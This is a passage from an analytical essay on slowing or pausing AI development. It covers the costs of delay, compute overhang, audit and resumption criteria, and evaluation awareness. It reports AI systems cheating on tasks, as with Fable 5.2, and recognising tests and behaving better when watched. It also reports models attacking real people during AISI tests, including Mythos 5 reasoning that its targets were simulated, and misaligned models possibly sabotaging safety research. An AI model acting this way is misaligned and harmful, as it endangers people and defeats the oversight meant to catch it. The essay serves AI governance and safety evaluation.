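The advice also fits automated AI research poorly. In the model, the danger begins at launch, and researchers can safely study the system beforehand. But a misaligned AI system could do harm as soon as the company starts using it internally, so a pause just before public deployment could come too late.

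### What waiting costs

Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people die each day from disease, ageing and other causes. That is about 62 million a year, or just under 0.8 percent of the world's population. If superintelligence would have prevented all of these deaths, a year's delay would prevent more deaths among living people than it caused only if it reduced the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points or more.

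This threshold is lower than the one in Bostrom's model, which uses 2.5 percent because it spreads people's deaths evenly over time. Most people are unlikely to die next year, so the model overstates the harm of a short delay. If the formula used 0.76 percent, the best wait in the earlier example would be more than four years instead of two and a half.

Counting future generations makes a much bigger difference. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the risk from AI against other threats to humanity's survival. If those threats have a 0.1 percent chance of destroying humanity each year, and the risk from AI starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's basic formula. Even so, Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and noted that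 selfish people should accept a higher risk.

In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent under present circumstances. Bostrom argues that older and sicker people should generally prefer an earlier launch because they are less likely to survive a delay. But Häggström, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65. Bostrom doesn't present the results as a policy recommendation, because real pauses have side effects that the model leaves out. For example, a moratorium with an exemption for national security could move AI development into the military, where outsiders would know less about it.

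What society loses from a slowdown also depends on what the slowdown restricts. A waiting period could postpone a cure that only a future model can find, but doctors and scientists could keep using existing models. Moving people and compute into these uses, as the Institute for Progress proposes, could make up for part of the loss. A ban on new data centres would increase the loss, because it would also limit computing power for applications that nobody considers dangerous.

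### Compute overhang

A pause can also increase the danger once it ends. Suppose a developer's computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each triple every year, so the effective size of its training runs grows ninefold. If it trains a new model every six months, each run is effectively three times as large as the last. If a one-year pause stops large runs while new chips keep arriving and small experiments continue, the first run after the pause could be nine times as large as the last one before it. Researchers would not get to study the model that would have come in between.

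| What stops for a year | Growth in computing power | Growth in efficiency | Possible jump afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 3 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| Large runs and growth in computing power | None | 3 times | 3 times |
| Large runs and research on efficiency | 3 times | None | 3 times |
| All of these | None | None | None |

A limit on computing power therefore removes only part of the overhang. It would have to cover all the chips a developer could use for training. Otherwise, the developer could buy chips to serve customers and switch them to training when the pause ended. The limit might also slow research on efficiency, if useful experiments need many chips.

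Better algorithms become a bigger problem the longer a pause lasts. At the same rate of improvement, four years would make training 81 times as efficient. The three-month run on 32,000 chips from the earlier example would then need about 400 chips, making it far easier to hide. Bostrom describes an extreme case in which a pause lasts until dangerous AI can run on consumer hardware and nobody can control it any longer.

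A government could reduce the jump by ending the pause in stages. It might allow the first new run to be three times as large as the last one before the pause, then require six months of study before the next. This would work only while the government could still enforce limits. If the pause ended because an agreement had collapsed, developers could use all the accumulated chips and algorithms at once. Pacing avoids much of the problem because developers keep training new models throughout.

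### What the extra time must produce

A delay reduces risk only if people use it to secure the models, work out how to align them, let outsiders check the results and decide what development to allow. The table shows roughly what they could do in delays of different lengths.

| Task | Weeks | Months | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Cut off internet access during tests | Rebuild test systems; restrict access to model weights | Protect weights from the best-equipped states |
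| Alignment research | Find the cause of one failure and retrain the model | Check that the repair also works on the next model | Develop methods for systems more capable than people |
| Independent assessment | Check one claim against company records | Investigate from inside the company | Build inspection technology for rival states |
| Public decisions | Issue an emergency order | Arrange a short joint halt | Pass and apply a law; negotiate a lasting treaty |

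A repair at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, is a real example of the shorter tasks. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AI agents acted against real people during one of its cybersecurity tests. The institute paused its riskiest tests and promised that, before resuming them, it would tighten controls on internet access, add live monitoring, and review how it designs tests. It reported the incident in August and resumed most testing around October 1. Even this fairly narrow repair took several teams weeks, and further work remained.

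A 14-day wait is too short for most independent assessment. METR needed eleven weeks to estimate the pace of research at Anthropic, so a similar investigation would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. Alignment research is the hardest to schedule because nobody knows how much is needed. Tasks that take years, such as passing a law and setting up a regulator, have to start before the slowdown does.

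### When development should resume

AISI stated its conditions for resuming before it did the work, so others could compare the work with the conditions. Conditions for resuming AI development are harder to write, because a developer can't check alignment as directly as it can check an internet connection.

Anthropic described one possible procedure on its alignment research blog in 2025. Researchers audit a model during training with several methods at once, including examining its internal workings. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. They repeat this until the model appears well aligned, or change plans if it keeps failing in the same way.

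Repeated attempts can produce a model that passes the audit without being aligned. Suppose a misaligned model has a 10 percent chance of passing. If the developer retrains and audits it ten times, and none of the repairs works, there is a 65 percent chance that it passes at least once. Outside evaluators should therefore withhold some tests from the developer, and the developer should have to disclose how many earlier versions failed.

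Passing a few tests is also weak evidence that a risk is low. Bostrom models tests in which a system with a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe passes 80 percent of the time. It would pass three tests in a row 51 percent of the time, and a system with a 10 percent risk would do so 73 percent of the time, so the results barely distinguish the two. A system with an 80 percent risk would pass all three less than 1 percent of the time. Such tests can rule out a very dangerous system without showing that one that passes is safe enough for billions of people to depend on.

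After a warning about misalignment, a reasonable standard would require developers to explain what caused it and to show that the repair works on tests they haven't seen and on a second model. They should also show how often their monitors catch sabotage attempts planted by evaluators. Outside evaluators should check all of this, including any evidence the company redacts from public reports. If nobody can explain the warning, good scores alone shouldn't be enough for developers to resume.

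A slowdown that ends on a fixed date gives developers little reason to meet these conditions, since they can wait. But one that ends only when the evidence is good enough might never end. Bostrom points out that people may keep deciding "not today" whenever a launch date arrives. A regulator could reduce both problems by reviewing the evidence every few months and publishing what is still missing.

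If a company slows down alone, its pause ends when a rival catches up. Bostrom considers this an advantage, since such a pause is unlikely to become permanent. But the company may resume before it has solved the problem that led it to pause.

### Why extra time may not produce a warning

The greatest difficulty is that a dangerous model may pass its tests because it recognises them. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) says models may be getting safer while getting harder to monitor.

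Anthropic has checked its models' internal activity for signs that they recognize tests. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. But Anthropic published little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, so it's hard to know how far to discount the model's good results.

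A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34 percent of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence that called the task part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same sentence hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. The experiment took a few days and used one unusual task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

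If tests reduced cheating only this much, developers could compensate by running more of them. At a cheating rate of 34 percent, eight runs give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case, and at 7 percent it takes 42 runs. But if a model misbehaved in only one recognisable test in 10,000, it would take about 30,000 runs, and no number of runs would catch a model that never misbehaved during tests.

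A model can do worse in a safety test than in real use, even if it recognises the test. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in similar real use at OpenAI. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring did, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. Models that misunderstand a test may therefore cause false alarms, which could trigger unnecessary slowdowns and make people less willing to respond to the next warning.

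Developers also should not dismiss bad behaviour on the grounds that the model believed it was in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines an AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people through the software they relied on. In recreations of the test, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

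Unnoticed misalignment also weakens the case for slowing down late. Suppose a company with a nine-month lead has AI systems do most of its safety research, and discovers after six months that they were misaligned. It can't trust their results, including any tests they designed, and has only three months left to redo the work. A company that slowed down earlier would have relied more on people and on weaker models, which are probably less able to sabotage research undetected.

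Supporters of a slowdown can reply that people can also discover misalignment outside formal tests. Someone might notice strange behaviour in ordinary use or in old logs, or invent a better way to examine a model's internal workings. If the chance of such a discovery were 5 percent each month, the chance of at least one would be 26 percent over six months and 71 percent over two years. Slower progress would also give researchers more time to study each generation of models before they face one that is better at hiding its aims.

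The reply is strongest if people keep finding new ways to detect hidden aims. If a model can hide its aims from every existing method, two years of using those methods may reveal no more than six months would. Some of the extra time therefore has to go into developing new detection methods and studying how models behave in ordinary use, where there are fewer signs of a test.
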